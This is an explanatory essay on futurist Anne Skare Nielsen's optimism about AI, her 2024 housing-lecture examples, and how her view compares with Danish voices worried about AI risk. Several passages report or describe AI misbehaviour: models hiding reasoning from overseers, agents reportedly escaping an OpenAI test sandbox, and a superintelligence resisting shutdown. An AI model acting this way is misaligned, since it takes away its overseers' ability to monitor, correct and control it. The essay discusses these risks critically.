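# Anne Skare Nielsen's optimism about artificial intelligence and technological change

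## Who is Anne Skare Nielsen, and what kind of optimist?

Anne Skare Nielsen is a Danish futurist (*fremtidsforsker*, "researcher of the future"). Futurists study trends and describe possible futures for a living, usually to help organisations decide what to do. Nielsen lectures, writes and advises organisations, and tells audiences that they can shape the future. Nielsen talks about artificial intelligence (AI) alongside changes in climate, working life, health care and local communities.

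Nielsen studied biology and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In 2003 they co-founded Future Navigator, a Copenhagen firm that sells talks, workshops and courses in spotting trends, and remained a partner until 2019. Nielsen is now Chief Futurist at Universal Futurist, a second firm they co-founded. They also presented *NewScience*, a science programme on the Danish channel TV 2 News, in 2015 and 2016.

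Much of the written record on Nielsen consists of speaker biographies written to attract conference audiences. Future Navigator's *Anne Skare Nielsen* compares Nielsen, a partner at the firm, to both a tornado and the calm eye of a hurricane, and says the firm's vision is to win the Nobel Peace Prize by transforming journalism, politics and education. The favourite projects it lists for Nielsen include work on constructive journalism (reporting that looks for solutions as well as problems) with the news department of DR, the Danish public broadcaster, and "secret stuff" for IKEA. As promotional text, it is decent evidence of how the firm wanted audiences to see Nielsen, but it doesn't show that the advice worked.

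According to *Speaker, Anne Skare*, another promotional biography, for a 2020 executive meeting, Nielsen is also a former member of the Danish Council on Ethics (Det Etiske Råd). The Council advises parliament, ministers and public authorities on questions such as gene technology and health care, and tries to get the public to debate them. It cannot make or enforce rules. Its 17 members serve for three years and can serve three more, according to the Council's *About us*.

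The dates of Nielsen's membership of Det Etiske Råd are hard to establish. *Åndelig omsorg for døende* (2002), the Council's statement on spiritual care for the dying, lists the members as of 1 March 2002, and Nielsen is not among them. Nor is Nielsen in the health ministry's lists for 1 January 2008 (Ministeriet for Sundhed og Forebyggelse, *Medlemmer af Det Etiske Råd pr. 1. januar 2008*, 2008) and 8 September 2009. The Nielsen on both of those is Elsebeth Gerner Nielsen, a college rector. A term between 2002 and the end of 2007 would fit these lists, but so would one after 2010, so it would be rash to credit Nielsen with any particular statement of the Council's.

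### The future people want

Futurists like Nielsen do not mainly sell predictions. In *Futures Studies*, Inayatullah (2013) defines the field as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. By this account, the field has moved over about fifty years from predicting the future to mapping several alternatives, and then to shaping the futures people desire.

If a town's school is losing pupils, a demographer can project how many will be left in ten years, which gives a probable future. A futurist might instead ask the residents what sort of town they want to live in by then, and what they would have to start doing now to get it. Their answer is a preferred future, one that people want and can work towards.

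The phrase "preferred future" is central to Nielsen's publicity. Future Navigator promises that Nielsen will help listeners "zoom in on your preferred future", and describes the work as radical change and "transformation of mindset". In the same biography, it credits Nielsen with the ability to "predict the future", but the aim is to turn the prediction into a vision that makes other people cheer.

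Future Navigator's *What are Future Studies* explains the thinking behind this. The page is unsigned, so it is better evidence of the firm's view than of Nielsen's own. The firm's branch of futures research examines what people might do, what would make sense, and which options are most desirable. The firm compares itself to a driving instructor, who teaches people to drive but lets them decide where to go.

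The client sorts trends with a test that Future Navigator's *Dictionary* gives as "do I have a choice?" A trend is "hard" if the answer is no and "soft" if it is yes. The client then maps both sorts and works out what to create, what to stop doing and which skills to train. No step requires anyone to estimate the probability of the good outcome. The firm is openly wary of extrapolating trends. Its example is that if the number of surrogate mothers rises from 8 to 64 in a year, it does not follow that there will be 16,777,216 two years later.

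None of this is unusual in the field. SF Encyclopedia's *Futures Studies* contrasts "pop futurists", who make confident predictions, with responsible practitioners, who accept that prediction has severe limits and help people picture the futures they prefer. Nielsen has the stage manner of a pop futurist but a method closer to that of the responsible practitioners.

### Two things that go by the name of optimism

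Optimism can be a forecast, the belief that a good outcome is likely, or an attitude, the choice to look for possibilities because it helps people act, whatever the odds. A person can easily have one without the other. A lifeboat crew may put the chance of finding a missing sailor alive at one in ten and still search as if the sailor were nearby. A homeowner may leave the windows unboarded because they feel certain that the storm will miss the house.

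Nielsen mostly expresses optimism as an attitude. In *Hvordan bliver man fremtidsforsker?* ("How do you become a futurist?"), which also recommends Nielsen's reading list, the firm Future Navigator describes the work as having a mindset that can see new solutions where others see problems, and as motivating people with a view of the future that sets the pulse racing. Another promotional biography, *Anne Skare Nielsen*, describes Nielsen as "spreading hope and enlightenment". Nielsen expresses a similar attitude in the slides for *Hvad siger fremtiden?* ("What does the future say?"), a Danish lecture from 2024, writing that a future you can see yourself in is always more fun, and adding a smiley. That remark is about how a picture of the future affects the person looking at it, and leaves open whether the picture will come true.

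There is some evidence for the other reading. Future Navigator's line "The future is not dangerous" sounds like an optimistic forecast, but it works better as reassurance than as an estimate of risk, because the firm has just told readers that it is normal to feel frightened and goes on to complain of an excessive focus on production and growth. "The future is fantastic", in Future Navigator's *The New Rules of The Game*, is an audience member's verdict on one of Nielsen's talks. It shows what one listener took from the talk, and listeners can easily mistake a speaker's attitude for a forecast.

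In the 2024 lecture, Nielsen predicts, without giving probabilities, that more care will take place locally, that more people will share more of what they own, and that AI will become "your best friend". The slides also contain some very bleak predictions, and how Nielsen handles those shows most clearly what sort of optimist Nielsen is.

### The method in the 2024 lecture

BL, the national federation of Danish non-profit housing associations, publishes the slides, and several are addressed directly to people who run such associations. The wording of each step below is Nielsen's, but how the steps connect is partly interpretation, because the slides contain a speaker's prompts rather than the full talk.

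Nielsen starts with irritation and tells the audience to seek it out. Each time something irritates you, you say "interesting" or "nådada", a Danish exclamation that means roughly "well, well", and then look for the message hidden in the irritation. Nielsen calls this "tourist mode", presumably because a tourist tends to be curious about an odd custom before judging it wrong. The aim is to interrupt your autopilot so that you see new possibilities instead of getting tunnel vision. The difficulty, Nielsen says, is to strike a balance between not caring and being at the mercy of your feelings.

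Suppose a tenant complains about the laundry room at every residents' meeting. The chair's reflex is to move on. With "nådada", the chair instead asks one more question, and perhaps learns that the laundry room is the only place this tenant meets the neighbours, and that the new booking system has emptied it.

Nielsen then makes a stronger claim, that irritating people are usually right. She puts it in brackets under the first of the lecture's three pieces of advice, which is to meet the world with an open mind. No evidence supports it as a statistical claim, and counterexamples are easy to think of. It is more useful as advice about where to look for assumptions to question. Other people tend to irritate us when their assumptions conflict with ours, and Future Navigator likewise recommends "seeking out irritation" as a way to question basic assumptions. By Nielsen's own rule, people who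 keep warning of disaster also deserve a hearing, because they irritate anyone who is trying to be cheerful.

Nielsen's second piece of advice is to wake "the empathetic rebel", someone who is allowed to feel slightly criminal. The example is a "gangsta" gardener, probably the American Ron Finley, who planted vegetables on a strip of city land in Los Angeles without permission. Nielsen also warns about people whom nobody listens to, writing that it takes a village to raise a child, but a child who does not feel included will burn the village down to feel the warmth.

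Nielsen's third piece of advice is to create the new rules of the game together, so that everyone can win without anyone losing. Frustrations and conflicts should lead to shared projects, and people should be able to feel that their effort makes a difference. In her view, the housing associations have a good deal of power they don't use, and they should use it jointly, for instance by reviving the old idea of the purchasing association.

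A recurring pun sums up most of Nielsen's outlook. Nielsen writes that the world is "af lave", a Danish idiom for out of joint, then corrects this to "ved at blive lavet", in the process of being made. The phrases sound alike because *lavet* is a form of the verb *lave*, to make. Both describe the same mess, but people who see it as unfinished can work on it instead of only deploring it. Nielsen takes a similar view of working life, accepting that we will have to work until we die, but not all the time. The result is a "pause society".

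Nielsen acknowledges danger. Under a heading that translates roughly as "we are getting more extreme commotion", Nielsen lists heat, drought, fires, floods, storms, famine, conflict, refugees and political unrest, and presents them as things that are coming. Later slides show an Earth on which all the ice has melted and the sea stands 67.5 metres higher, enough to submerge most of Denmark, though Nielsen gives no date or likelihood for this. Someone who held only the forecasting kind of optimism would have trouble putting such a slide in an upbeat lecture. The tone is still odd, because *halløj*, the word for "commotion", is a jolly one, closer to "hullabaloo" than to "catastrophe", and a listener might fairly find it too light for famine.

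In the last step, straight after the flood, Nielsen tells the audience to choose the things that really concern them and say "det rager mig ikke" ("that's no concern of mine") to the rest. The goal is to master your own life, in solidarity with others, and to build resilience locally. Read generously, this is advice about attention, since nobody can work on nine disasters at once and a person who tries will probably end up working on none of them.

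### What the attitude can and cannot settle

The obvious objection is that a motivating attitude is not evidence about outcomes. A lecture may leave people feeling able to act, but that feeling does not by itself change the sea level.

Future Navigator comes close to making this mistake when it brings up Columbus. The firm suggests that his ships would probably never have sailed if he had needed to produce an evidence-based analysis of the chances of finding new land. That may be right, but Columbus was trying to reach Asia, and the sceptics who thought it was much too far away were correct. His crew survived because they came upon a continent that nobody had planned for. Essays on futures studies don't quote explorers who were just as confident but less lucky, so the example is weak evidence of how often boldness succeeds.

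Two of Nielsen's steps have the same weakness. Rules under which everyone wins are a good goal, but in some conflicts only one side can have what both want, and good will does not help people identify those conflicts in advance. Letting go of whatever does not concern you is sensible for one person, but if everyone lets go of the same remote danger, which is the easiest kind to let go of, nobody will work on it.

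The best reply is that some outcomes depend on what people believe about them. Future Navigator says that "megatrends", the large trends that powerful people agree are important, can become self-fulfilling prophecies because of that agreement. Its example is urbanisation. World leaders and construction companies treat the growth of cities as inevitable and build for it, which keeps cities growing, but the trend could reverse if enough people decided that the best lives were elsewhere. In such cases, a person who waits for good odds before acting helps to keep the odds poor, so Nielsen's kind of optimism is a sound policy even though it is not a prediction.

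History gives the reply limited support. In Edge's *Optimism*, a Copenhagen science writer recalls that in the early 1980s serious intellectuals doubted, with good reason, that humanity would survive the threat of nuclear war. Then disarmament began and the mood changed. The gloomy forecasts were wrong, but this may have been partly because of the gloom itself, since people who don't fear nuclear war have little reason to disarm.

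The reply also applies only where people have a choice. By Future Navigator's own test, belief and effort can change a soft trend, while a hard trend arrives whatever anyone thinks of it. The firm's examples of hard trends include digitisation, automation and monitoring. An optimistic attitude can still help people decide how to respond to these trends, but they need another source to tell them how likely different outcomes are.

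## Does Nielsen see AI as an opportunity or a threat?

In the 2024 lecture, Nielsen presents AI as an opportunity. She introduces it with the line "AI bliver jeres bedste ven" ("AI becomes your best friend") and gives two examples, a free refrigerator and a service that creates recipes based on food prices. AI is missing from the later slide on heat, famine and political unrest, and no slide mentions the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. That doesn't tell us whether Nielsen shares the fear, because someone speaking to housing boards leaves out most of what they think.

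Both of Nielsen's examples of AI as a "best friend" are about groceries. They describe a useful friend, who knows what is in your kitchen and what cabbage costs this week. An English reader might think instead of chatbots that keep lonely people company. Nielsen may have had this partly in mind, since the line before the "best friend" one predicts "more mix" in patterns of friends and family. Nielsen also sounds surer of the friendship than of the products, saying that AI "becomes" your best friend but that the refrigerator only "could" become free.

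Nielsen appears to have given the lecture at BL's 2024 conference for the boards of housing organisations, in Nyborg, though the slides don't name the event. Hansen and Larsen ran a workshop there on 21 September (*Bæredygtige fællesskaber*, "Sustainable communities", 2024). More than a million people live in Danish non-profit housing, according to BL's *Almene boliger*, and residents have a direct say in decisions about rent, maintenance and social activities. The conference was not about AI. Lene Espersen, a former government minister, spoke on the challenges and opportunities of sustainability (*Bæredygtighed*, 2024). This setting probably explains why Nielsen introduces AI through food waste and shared purchases.

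A week later Nielsen spoke about the working life of the future at an autumn conference in Copenhagen for members of IDA, the Danish society of engineers. The programme from IDA (2024) lists David Guldager, a technology expert, as the speaker for a lecture on the latest trends in AI and what they mean for the audience's professional lives. Nielsen may well have talked about AI at the conference or elsewhere, but what follows is based only on the Nyborg lecture.

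### The free refrigerator

In Nielsen's first example, the household pays nothing for the refrigerator and gets its food by subscription. The refrigerator monitors "health, preferences, food waste, etc." and exchanges data with household waste sorting. In this future, everything carries a deposit, as bottles and cans already do in Denmark. Good behaviour earns a reward, such as eggs, kitchen roll or the loan of a car. Nielsen cites a refrigerator from Haier, the Chinese appliance maker, as an example.

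To restock itself, such a refrigerator has to record what goes in and what comes out. To measure waste, it also has to record what the household throws away, which is presumably why Nielsen links it to waste sorting. She does not explain how it would monitor health. It could estimate it from the food or use another source, such as a watch or a medical record. After a few months, the supplier would have a fair idea from the food alone of when the family eats, how much beer it drinks, who has given up meat and when the eldest child moved out. It might also suspect a pregnancy before relatives knew. The verb Nielsen uses for the link to waste sorting, *samkøre*, is also the ordinary Danish word for matching one register of personal data against another.

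The household is the most obvious candidate to pay for the "free" refrigerator. In an invented example, the refrigerator costs 6,000 kroner and lasts ten years, which is 50 kroner a month, and the family spends 4,000 kroner a month on food. The supplier could recover the cost by adding 1.25 per cent to food prices, and few families would notice. It could also charge food producers for a place on the shelf, or sell data on people's eating habits.

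The same calculation can favour the household. If better planning saves the family a twentieth of its food, that is 200 kroner a month, enough to pay for the refrigerator four times over. The supplier and the family would both be better off, and the family would throw away less food. Nielsen's hope for arrangements in which everyone wins is therefore reasonable here, at least financially.

It is harder to put a price on losing privacy, the freedom to shop around and an easy way to cancel. A family that cancels the subscription presumably loses the refrigerator too, so it can't switch to a cheaper supplier as easily as it can switch supermarkets. Nielsen lists the monitoring as one of the refrigerator's functions and mentions none of these losses, though they may have come up in the spoken lecture.

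Rewarding good behaviour also raises the question of who decides what counts as good. If the supplier decides, it may mean buying the supplier's own brand. If the housing association decides, the landlord is grading what tenants eat, and a neighbour may see the grades. A nurse whose dinners keep spoiling because of night shifts would score badly through no fault of their own. A tenant who wanted to borrow the car could cheat by putting leftovers in a neighbour's bin.

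But data that one tenant finds intrusive can help another. Nielsen predicts elsewhere in the lecture that more care will take place locally. If an 84-year-old who lives alone hasn't opened the refrigerator since yesterday morning, many families would be glad to get a message. Whether the monitoring is a benefit or a drawback depends on who receives the data and whether the old person agreed to be monitored.

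Nielsen's second example, an AI system that tracks food prices and puts together recipes, is much easier to like. Nielsen names the Inflation Cookbook as a case. A basic version of such a system needs no information about the household. If leeks are cheap in the shops, it can suggest leek soup. The household gets a cheaper dinner and at most gives up the meal it wanted.

The service would also suit the purchasing associations that Nielsen wants to revive. If 500 households agree on leek soup, someone can order the leeks in bulk and ask for a discount. Nielsen sums up this part of the lecture with a pun, from *forbrug* (consumption) to *brug for* (need of), and with the equation "access to = wealth". People need cold milk and the occasional use of a car, but they may not need to own the refrigerator or the car.

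One problem with the equation is that people who only have access to a refrigerator depend on whoever grants it, while owners can ignore the manufacturer. Nielsen's appeal to the associations to use their power together partly answers this objection, though the slides don't connect the two. A single tenant can only accept or refuse the supplier's contract, but a group of associations that buys for tens of thousands of homes could insist that the supplier delete the data when a tenant leaves, publish its prices and let people keep the refrigerator if they cancel.

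Associations could start small. Hansen and Larsen told the workshop that one association, DOMI Bolig, has a pool of 100,000 kroner for residents' projects. Each project can receive up to 20,000 kroner, and the application can be no longer than one page. They also asked the boards how they would find out what residents need and how they would measure results. Anyone who offers the boards a free refrigerator should have to answer both questions.

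### The car and the driving licence

On another slide, Nielsen asks, "What came first? The car or the driving licence?" The answer is the car. Nielsen doesn't spell out the moral, but the natural reading is that rules should follow use, because society can better see what rules it needs once people have tried an invention. On this reading, it is a mistake to want all the rules for AI in place before anybody uses it.

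This inference is tentative. The car question comes well before the AI slides, right after the pun about a world being made, so it may be about change in general. It also leads into slides that sort people into "tysserne" and "tosserne", roughly the hushers and the crackpots, and then introduce visionary community-builders who struggle with "the right thing". Nielsen may only mean that people can start before anyone has certified them, which would suit a lecture that invites its audience to feel slightly criminal. A driving licence also proves a skill, so she could also mean that people have to learn to handle what they have invented.

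The reading about rules is still the best-supported account of how Nielsen weighs risk against possibility. Nielsen's third piece of advice is to help create the new rules of the game, and the Danish verb, *medskab*, literally means "co-create". Nielsen also tells the associations that they have always created new playing fields. On this reading, new technology is coming anyway, and people deal with its risks by helping to write its rules. Nielsen never proposes holding a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe, at least in the slides.

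The point about the car is historically sound. The rules did follow use, but far too slowly. Denmark's oldest car, the Hammel, probably dates from the late 1880s, and the first Danish motoring law from 1903. In Britain, drivers needed a licence from 1904, but anyone could buy one over the counter, and the driving test became compulsory only in 1935. By then, more than 7,000 people a year were dying on British roads.

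Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have written good rules for cars in 1885. A British law of 1865, written for heavy steam engines, limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk in front with a red flag. The law was useless for cars, and Parliament had to repeal it before people could learn what motoring was like, including its dangers.

### When it is safe to learn from use

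Learning from use works well when people can see the harm, when the harm stays limited while they learn, and when they can undo what caused it. Car crashes meet the first two conditions fairly well. Everyone can see a crash, and although it can be terrible for the people in and around the car, it injures only them. A government that counts crashes can lower the speed limit the next year.

Other harms from cars do not meet those conditions. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and rich countries took until around the end of the century to get rid of it, partly because nobody can see exhaust fumes lower a child's intelligence by a few points. Carbon dioxide is worse because it stays in the air long after it is emitted. Cars cause some of the heat and flooding on Nielsen's own slide about "extreme commotion", and licensing drivers would not have prevented it.

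The refrigerator falls somewhere in between. If it orders eleven litres of milk, the family will notice and complain. A slow rise in prices is harder to spot, because the family no longer compares labels in a shop. A health profile that the supplier has already sold is almost impossible to get back. The family can safely learn from mistakes like the milk order, but it needs a rule in advance to protect the health profile. That rule already exists in EU data protection law, which has given health data special protection since a directive of 1995, almost thirty years before the lecture.

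The most capable AI models are a much harder case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of misbehavior. This helps only if the model does its hard thinking in writing and records it accurately. If it works out a hard problem without writing anything down, or leaves out the awkward parts, overseers can judge it only by its actions, and a harmful action can look like a routine one, such as copying a file.

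A model like that would fail the first condition. Motorists in 1910 could see when a car had crashed. If a model can cause harm without leaving a trace that an overseer would recognise, more use does not reliably lead to more learning, and a long period without visible accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a car.

The speed of AI development makes this worse. Britain had three decades between its first driving licences and its compulsory test. In *Trygg KI* ("Safe AI"), a Norwegian opinion piece from 19 November, Wold (2026) reports that a leading AI company says AI is now speeding up its own development so much that the company has crossed its own safety threshold. Wold argues that we cannot assume the development will slow down by itself. If it doesn't, the technology will have changed by the time the rules are ready. The company's threshold is also a small example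 of a rule set before the event it covered. It was useful because it gave people something definite to notice, even if it did not stop anything.

The best reply on Nielsen's behalf is that rules written before a technology is in use may miss the real problems, as the red flag rule did. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had a similar gap. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT later made famous, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

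This is a good argument against trying to write every rule in advance, but a weaker one for letting the public do the experimenting. Developers can also learn from use by running a new model in a sandbox, a closed test environment where its mistakes should hurt nobody outside. Similarly, learner drivers practise in real traffic before they have a licence, but with an instructor beside them who also has a brake pedal.

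A housing association could try out the refrigerator in twenty flats for six months, with a promise that the supplier will delete the data afterwards, and write the permanent rules once the tenants have found out what annoys them. That would follow Nielsen's advice and be fairly safe. But the same boards have very little say over how an AI company monitors its most capable models, however well they pool their buying power. For those models, the companies or governments have to provide the second brake pedal before the drive begins.

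## How does this view compare with more worried voices?

Nielsen mainly asks what an audience can do with coming technology, while the people who worry most about AI ask how badly it could go and how likely that is. One person could agree with both, but they do conflict in places, especially over what people lose when AI takes over the irritating parts of life.

### The warning from inside the companies

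The most alarming forecasts in the Danish debate of 2026 came from people who build AI. Andersson (2026) describes one example in the Danish magazine RÆSON, in *Derfor frygter de, der bygger AI, for menneskehedens fremtid* ("Why those who build AI fear for humanity's future"). On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude. He had spent three years doing research there and at its competitor OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the probability that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

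This is a claim about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk of this. He worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and expects the danger to come from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Andersson also quotes Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, or getting AI to act as people intend. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on the day news of Coxon's resignation broke, and wrote that there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

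The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, explains how this could happen. Once AI can do AI research, a company could run hundreds of thousands or even millions of digital researchers. Each improvement would make them better at finding the next one, and superintelligence might emerge within months. The outcome would then depend on the machines' motives, and nobody has a convincing plan for aligning those with ours. Even without ill will toward us, a system with almost any ambitious aim would have a reason to secure computers and electricity, and to stop people from switching it off.

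The predicted speed is the most doubtful part of the argument. A million digital researchers would still have to wait for time on the same computers to run their experiments, so progress might take years. That would give people longer to notice trouble, but they would still lack a plan.

Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, since there is no record of similar extinctions to calculate it from. His admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is better evidence. Saying that it doesn't know how to control its next product would be an odd way for a company to advertise, even though AI companies have some interest in making their products sound powerful. A 10 per cent risk is also large. A 10 per cent chance of losing all six million Danes has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 600,000.

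Some experts think extinction is the wrong thing to discuss. Two days after Coxon's announcement, several argued in Politiken's *Der er et spørgsmål, vi bør stille os selv* (2026) ("There is a question we should ask ourselves") that it makes more sense to deal with AI's many other dangers than with a future dystopia. The researchers interviewed included Jonathan Rystrøm of Oxford, who is writing a PhD on AI in the public sector. The argument has some force, because a bad system in a job centre harms people now. But losing control of an AI system is no longer only a future danger. Politiken also reports that AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment at OpenAI, which helped to start the debate.

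Rune Nyrup, a philosopher at Aarhus University, worries that people can't tell when to trust a complex AI system or predict when it will fail. In *Philosopher on AI*, an interview published around New Year 2026 in the university's newspaper, Omnibus, he explains that this is because the system finds patterns in a mass of data and encodes them in a model that people struggle to understand. His worry covers both kinds of danger, since a job centre has this problem with a system that ranks the unemployed, and Anthropic would have it with a superintelligence.

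Nyrup also feared that new breakthroughs would arrive while society was still dealing with the last generation of AI. He passed on a prediction that, within a year, AI would solve research problems that had defeated mathematicians. The prediction came true; in May 2026, for instance, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In Nyrup's view, AI that can do research mathematics can also do homework, and teachers don't know how to stop it from getting in the way of pupils' own skills.

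### What people hand over

Christiane Vejlø, a technology expert and, like Nielsen, an analyst of the future, thinks we endanger our humanity as we delegate responsibility, practical tasks and friction to AI. She makes this argument in a June 2026 interview in Politiken, *Der er en ganske stor sandsynlighed for, at vi slet ikke eksisterer* ("There is quite a high probability that we won't exist at all"). She also thinks the general public has not understood what it is already giving up, and she wants people to demand regulation.

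According to Momme (2026), in *Kunstig intelligens er ved at fravriste os alt det* ("Artificial intelligence is wresting everything from us"), Vejlø believes that AI threatens friction as well as human closeness and work. Friction is the least obvious of these. If a teenager asks a chatbot to write the message that ends a friendship, the message may be kind and spare both friends an awkward hour, but a teenager who does this every time never learns to sit through one. The relatives in the title of Vejlø's new book, *Pinlige onkler* ("Embarrassing Uncles"), are presumably valuable for the same reason, since families don't choose them but have to get along with them anyway.

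Vejlø's claim that we may well not exist in 100 years is much bigger. She fears for both humanity as a quality (*menneskelighed*) and humanity as a species (*menneskehed*). The Danish words are almost the same, but the two fears need different arguments. People could lose their patience and most of their practical skills and still survive. Perhaps people who had handed over enough decisions could no longer take one back when it mattered. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish "quite a high probability" of extinction.

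The claim about friction is harder for Nielsen to answer. In the 2024 lecture, Nielsen tells the audience to seek out irritation because it contains a message, but also promises them AI as a best friend. The more irritation this friend spares people, the fewer of those messages they will hear. If an AI system had replied politely within seconds to the tenant who kept complaining about the laundry room, the chair of the housing association would never have found out why the room mattered.

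### The hopeful and the undecided

Nielsen could reply, as Liselotte Lyngsø argues, that AI gives people more time for each other. Lyngsø is a futurist at Future Navigator, the firm Nielsen co-founded. In *The Future of Work with AI* and the firm's other promotional posts, she describes AI as freeing people to be more human. Her best example is Danish social workers who let AI do the paperwork so they can listen to children. But the employer decides whether children get that extra time, and may prefer to assign each social worker more cases.

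Lyngsø makes bolder forecasts than Nielsen. She expected AI to become everyone's butler in 2025, and says that it makes young workers 43 per cent more efficient and experienced ones 17 per cent. She has also warned that deepfakes, convincing fabricated images or recordings, can lead to scams and fake news. Her view of friction is closer to Vejlø's than her enthusiasm suggests. Future Navigator describes communities as demanding and often full of conflict, which makes them easy to avoid now that technology can give us exactly what we want to hear. Lyngsø thinks avoiding them is a shame, because people need communities to decide which technologies they want.

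The Danish investor Lars Tvede is an optimist who makes forecasts. He told Momme (2026), in *Der er AI-skeptikere, og så er der Lars Tvede* ("There are AI sceptics, and then there is Lars Tvede"), that by far the most likely scenario is that "we land in a good place". He expects people to find their lives far more meaningful in 2050, though he also thinks democracy will struggle. In his new book, AI takes over nearly all work. The reviewer Ørholst (2026), in *Lars Tvede sender mennesket på pension i 2050* ("Lars Tvede sends humankind into retirement in 2050"), calls the vision fascinating but asks who will earn the money when machines do the work. He also notes that books about the future have often been wrong.

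The question about money may be connected to the trouble for democracy. If most income goes to the owners of the machines, everyone else lives on what the owners or the state hand out. A government that doesn't need its citizens' labour also has less reason to listen to them. Tvede may have other reasons in mind.

Tvede and Vejlø disagree about meaning. Tvede expects people to find more of it once AI has taken over the work, while Vejlø counts work among the things under threat. Pensioners are the closest we have to a test case. Many are happy without a job, but they have had a working life first, and they can see that other people still need things done. Nielsen instead predicts that we will work until we die, with pauses.

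Tvede and Hubinger, by contrast, may not disagree about the odds. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome, a 12 per cent chance of extinction, and an 8 per cent chance of something in between. Tvede would be right that the good outcome is by far the most likely, and Hubinger that the risk of extinction is above 10 per cent. They would still have to settle how much attention the world should give that risk.

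Sofie Hvitved of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies says that a futurist should encourage neither techno-optimism nor fear. In *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*, an interview from about the beginning of 2025 in the institute's magazine, FARSIGHT, Hvitved tells people who feel anxious about AI that they are right to, but worries mostly that fear may lead people to believe, falsely, that heavy regulation can stop AI. They might then not take part in building it.

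This doesn't contradict Vejlø, because regulation can steer a technology without stopping it. It fits less well with calls to halt the most dangerous work. In the same interview, Hvitved's colleague Bugge Holm Hansen complains that a handful of private companies do much of the development, with little democratic oversight. That concentration is a good reason to worry about the companies' power, but regulators would also have fewer companies to deal with.

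Of the people compared here, only Hubinger puts a number on the outcome:

| | What is at stake | Period | Who should act | Forecast or attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | Daily life and local communities | No date | Associations, acting together | Mostly attitude |
| Hubinger, quoted by Andersson | Human survival | Ten years | AI companies, which lack a plan | Forecast |
| Vejlø | Closeness, meaning, perhaps survival | Now and the next 100 years | Citizens, by demanding regulation | Forecast with a call to act |
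| Nyrup | Our understanding of what we build | 2026 | Scientists and teachers | A worry without odds |
| Tvede | Work, meaning, democracy | Until 2050 | – | Forecast |
| Lyngsø | Time for human contact | 2025 and after | Workers and leaders | Both |
| Hvitved | How people think and decide | No date | Anyone willing to help build AI | Mostly attitude |

### If irritating people are usually right

Nielsen's rule that irritating people are usually right ought to cover people who warn about AI. *Himmerland møder fremtiden* ("Himmerland meets the future"; Buch, 2017) lists Henrik Good Hovgaard with Nielsen under Future Navigator. Hovgaard teaches the same technique with an extra step, telling irritated people to ask what "they" are right about.

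Coxon is right that the companies are heading for superintelligence without a plan for aligning it, and Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, concedes this. Coxon may well be wrong about the timing. His message is also less hopeless than the headlines. Thomsen (2026), in *AI-forsker siger op* ("AI researcher resigns"), reports that Coxon ended his post by saying he was optimistic about the possibilities for coordination. Like Nielsen, he wants people to act together.

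However, the rule doesn't help a listener decide whom to believe. Tvede irritates the worried, and experts who dismiss the risk of extinction irritate them even more, so by the same rule all of them are usually right. Hovgaard lists "sceptical" among the bad results of irritation, next to "judgemental" and "blocked". This is poor advice on AI, because a listener who is curious but never sceptical will agree with whoever spoke last.

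Anyone who follows the rule has to take extinction seriously. That makes Nielsen's last piece of advice, to let go of whatever doesn't concern you, awkward to apply, because extinction concerns everybody and almost nobody can do much about it alone. The housing associations could use their joint power here too. Their national federation could ask every party in parliament who should inspect AI models, since it can't do so itself.

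### Does alarm or hope get people to act?

Haggstrom (2024) describes risks in both optimism and pessimism. Too much optimism may lead decision-makers to press ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, while the extra caution that comes from too much pessimism is less obviously catastrophic. But a very gloomy message may make researchers and the public give up. Haggstrom began to take this second risk seriously in 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety admired by many people working on the problem, published essays that gave humanity very little chance.

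Alarm can also lead people to do the wrong thing. An essay in New Humanist argues that the fear of AI killing us all is growing among people in power and could itself threaten our safety and stability. For example, a government that believes a rival is months away from superintelligence might rush its own project or attack the rival's.

Experiments suggest that frightening messages have a modest effect on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum, Hepler, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 papers with about 27,000 participants. They found that a randomly chosen person who had received such a message would score higher than one from a comparison group about 58 times in 100. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something effective, and when they asked for a single action instead of a lasting habit. The team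 found no conditions under which fear backfired.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks hope alone is the better motive, but it doesn't prove the pure alarmist right either. The experiments were mostly about dangers with an obvious response. A reader who is afraid of smoking can quit, but a reader who is afraid of superintelligence has no equally obvious next step. Coxon warns forcefully of the danger but says little about what an ordinary Dane should do about it. Nielsen gives her audience plenty to do in her lecture but doesn't mention this danger. Vejlø comes closest to doing both, because she frightens her readers and then gives them something definite to demand.
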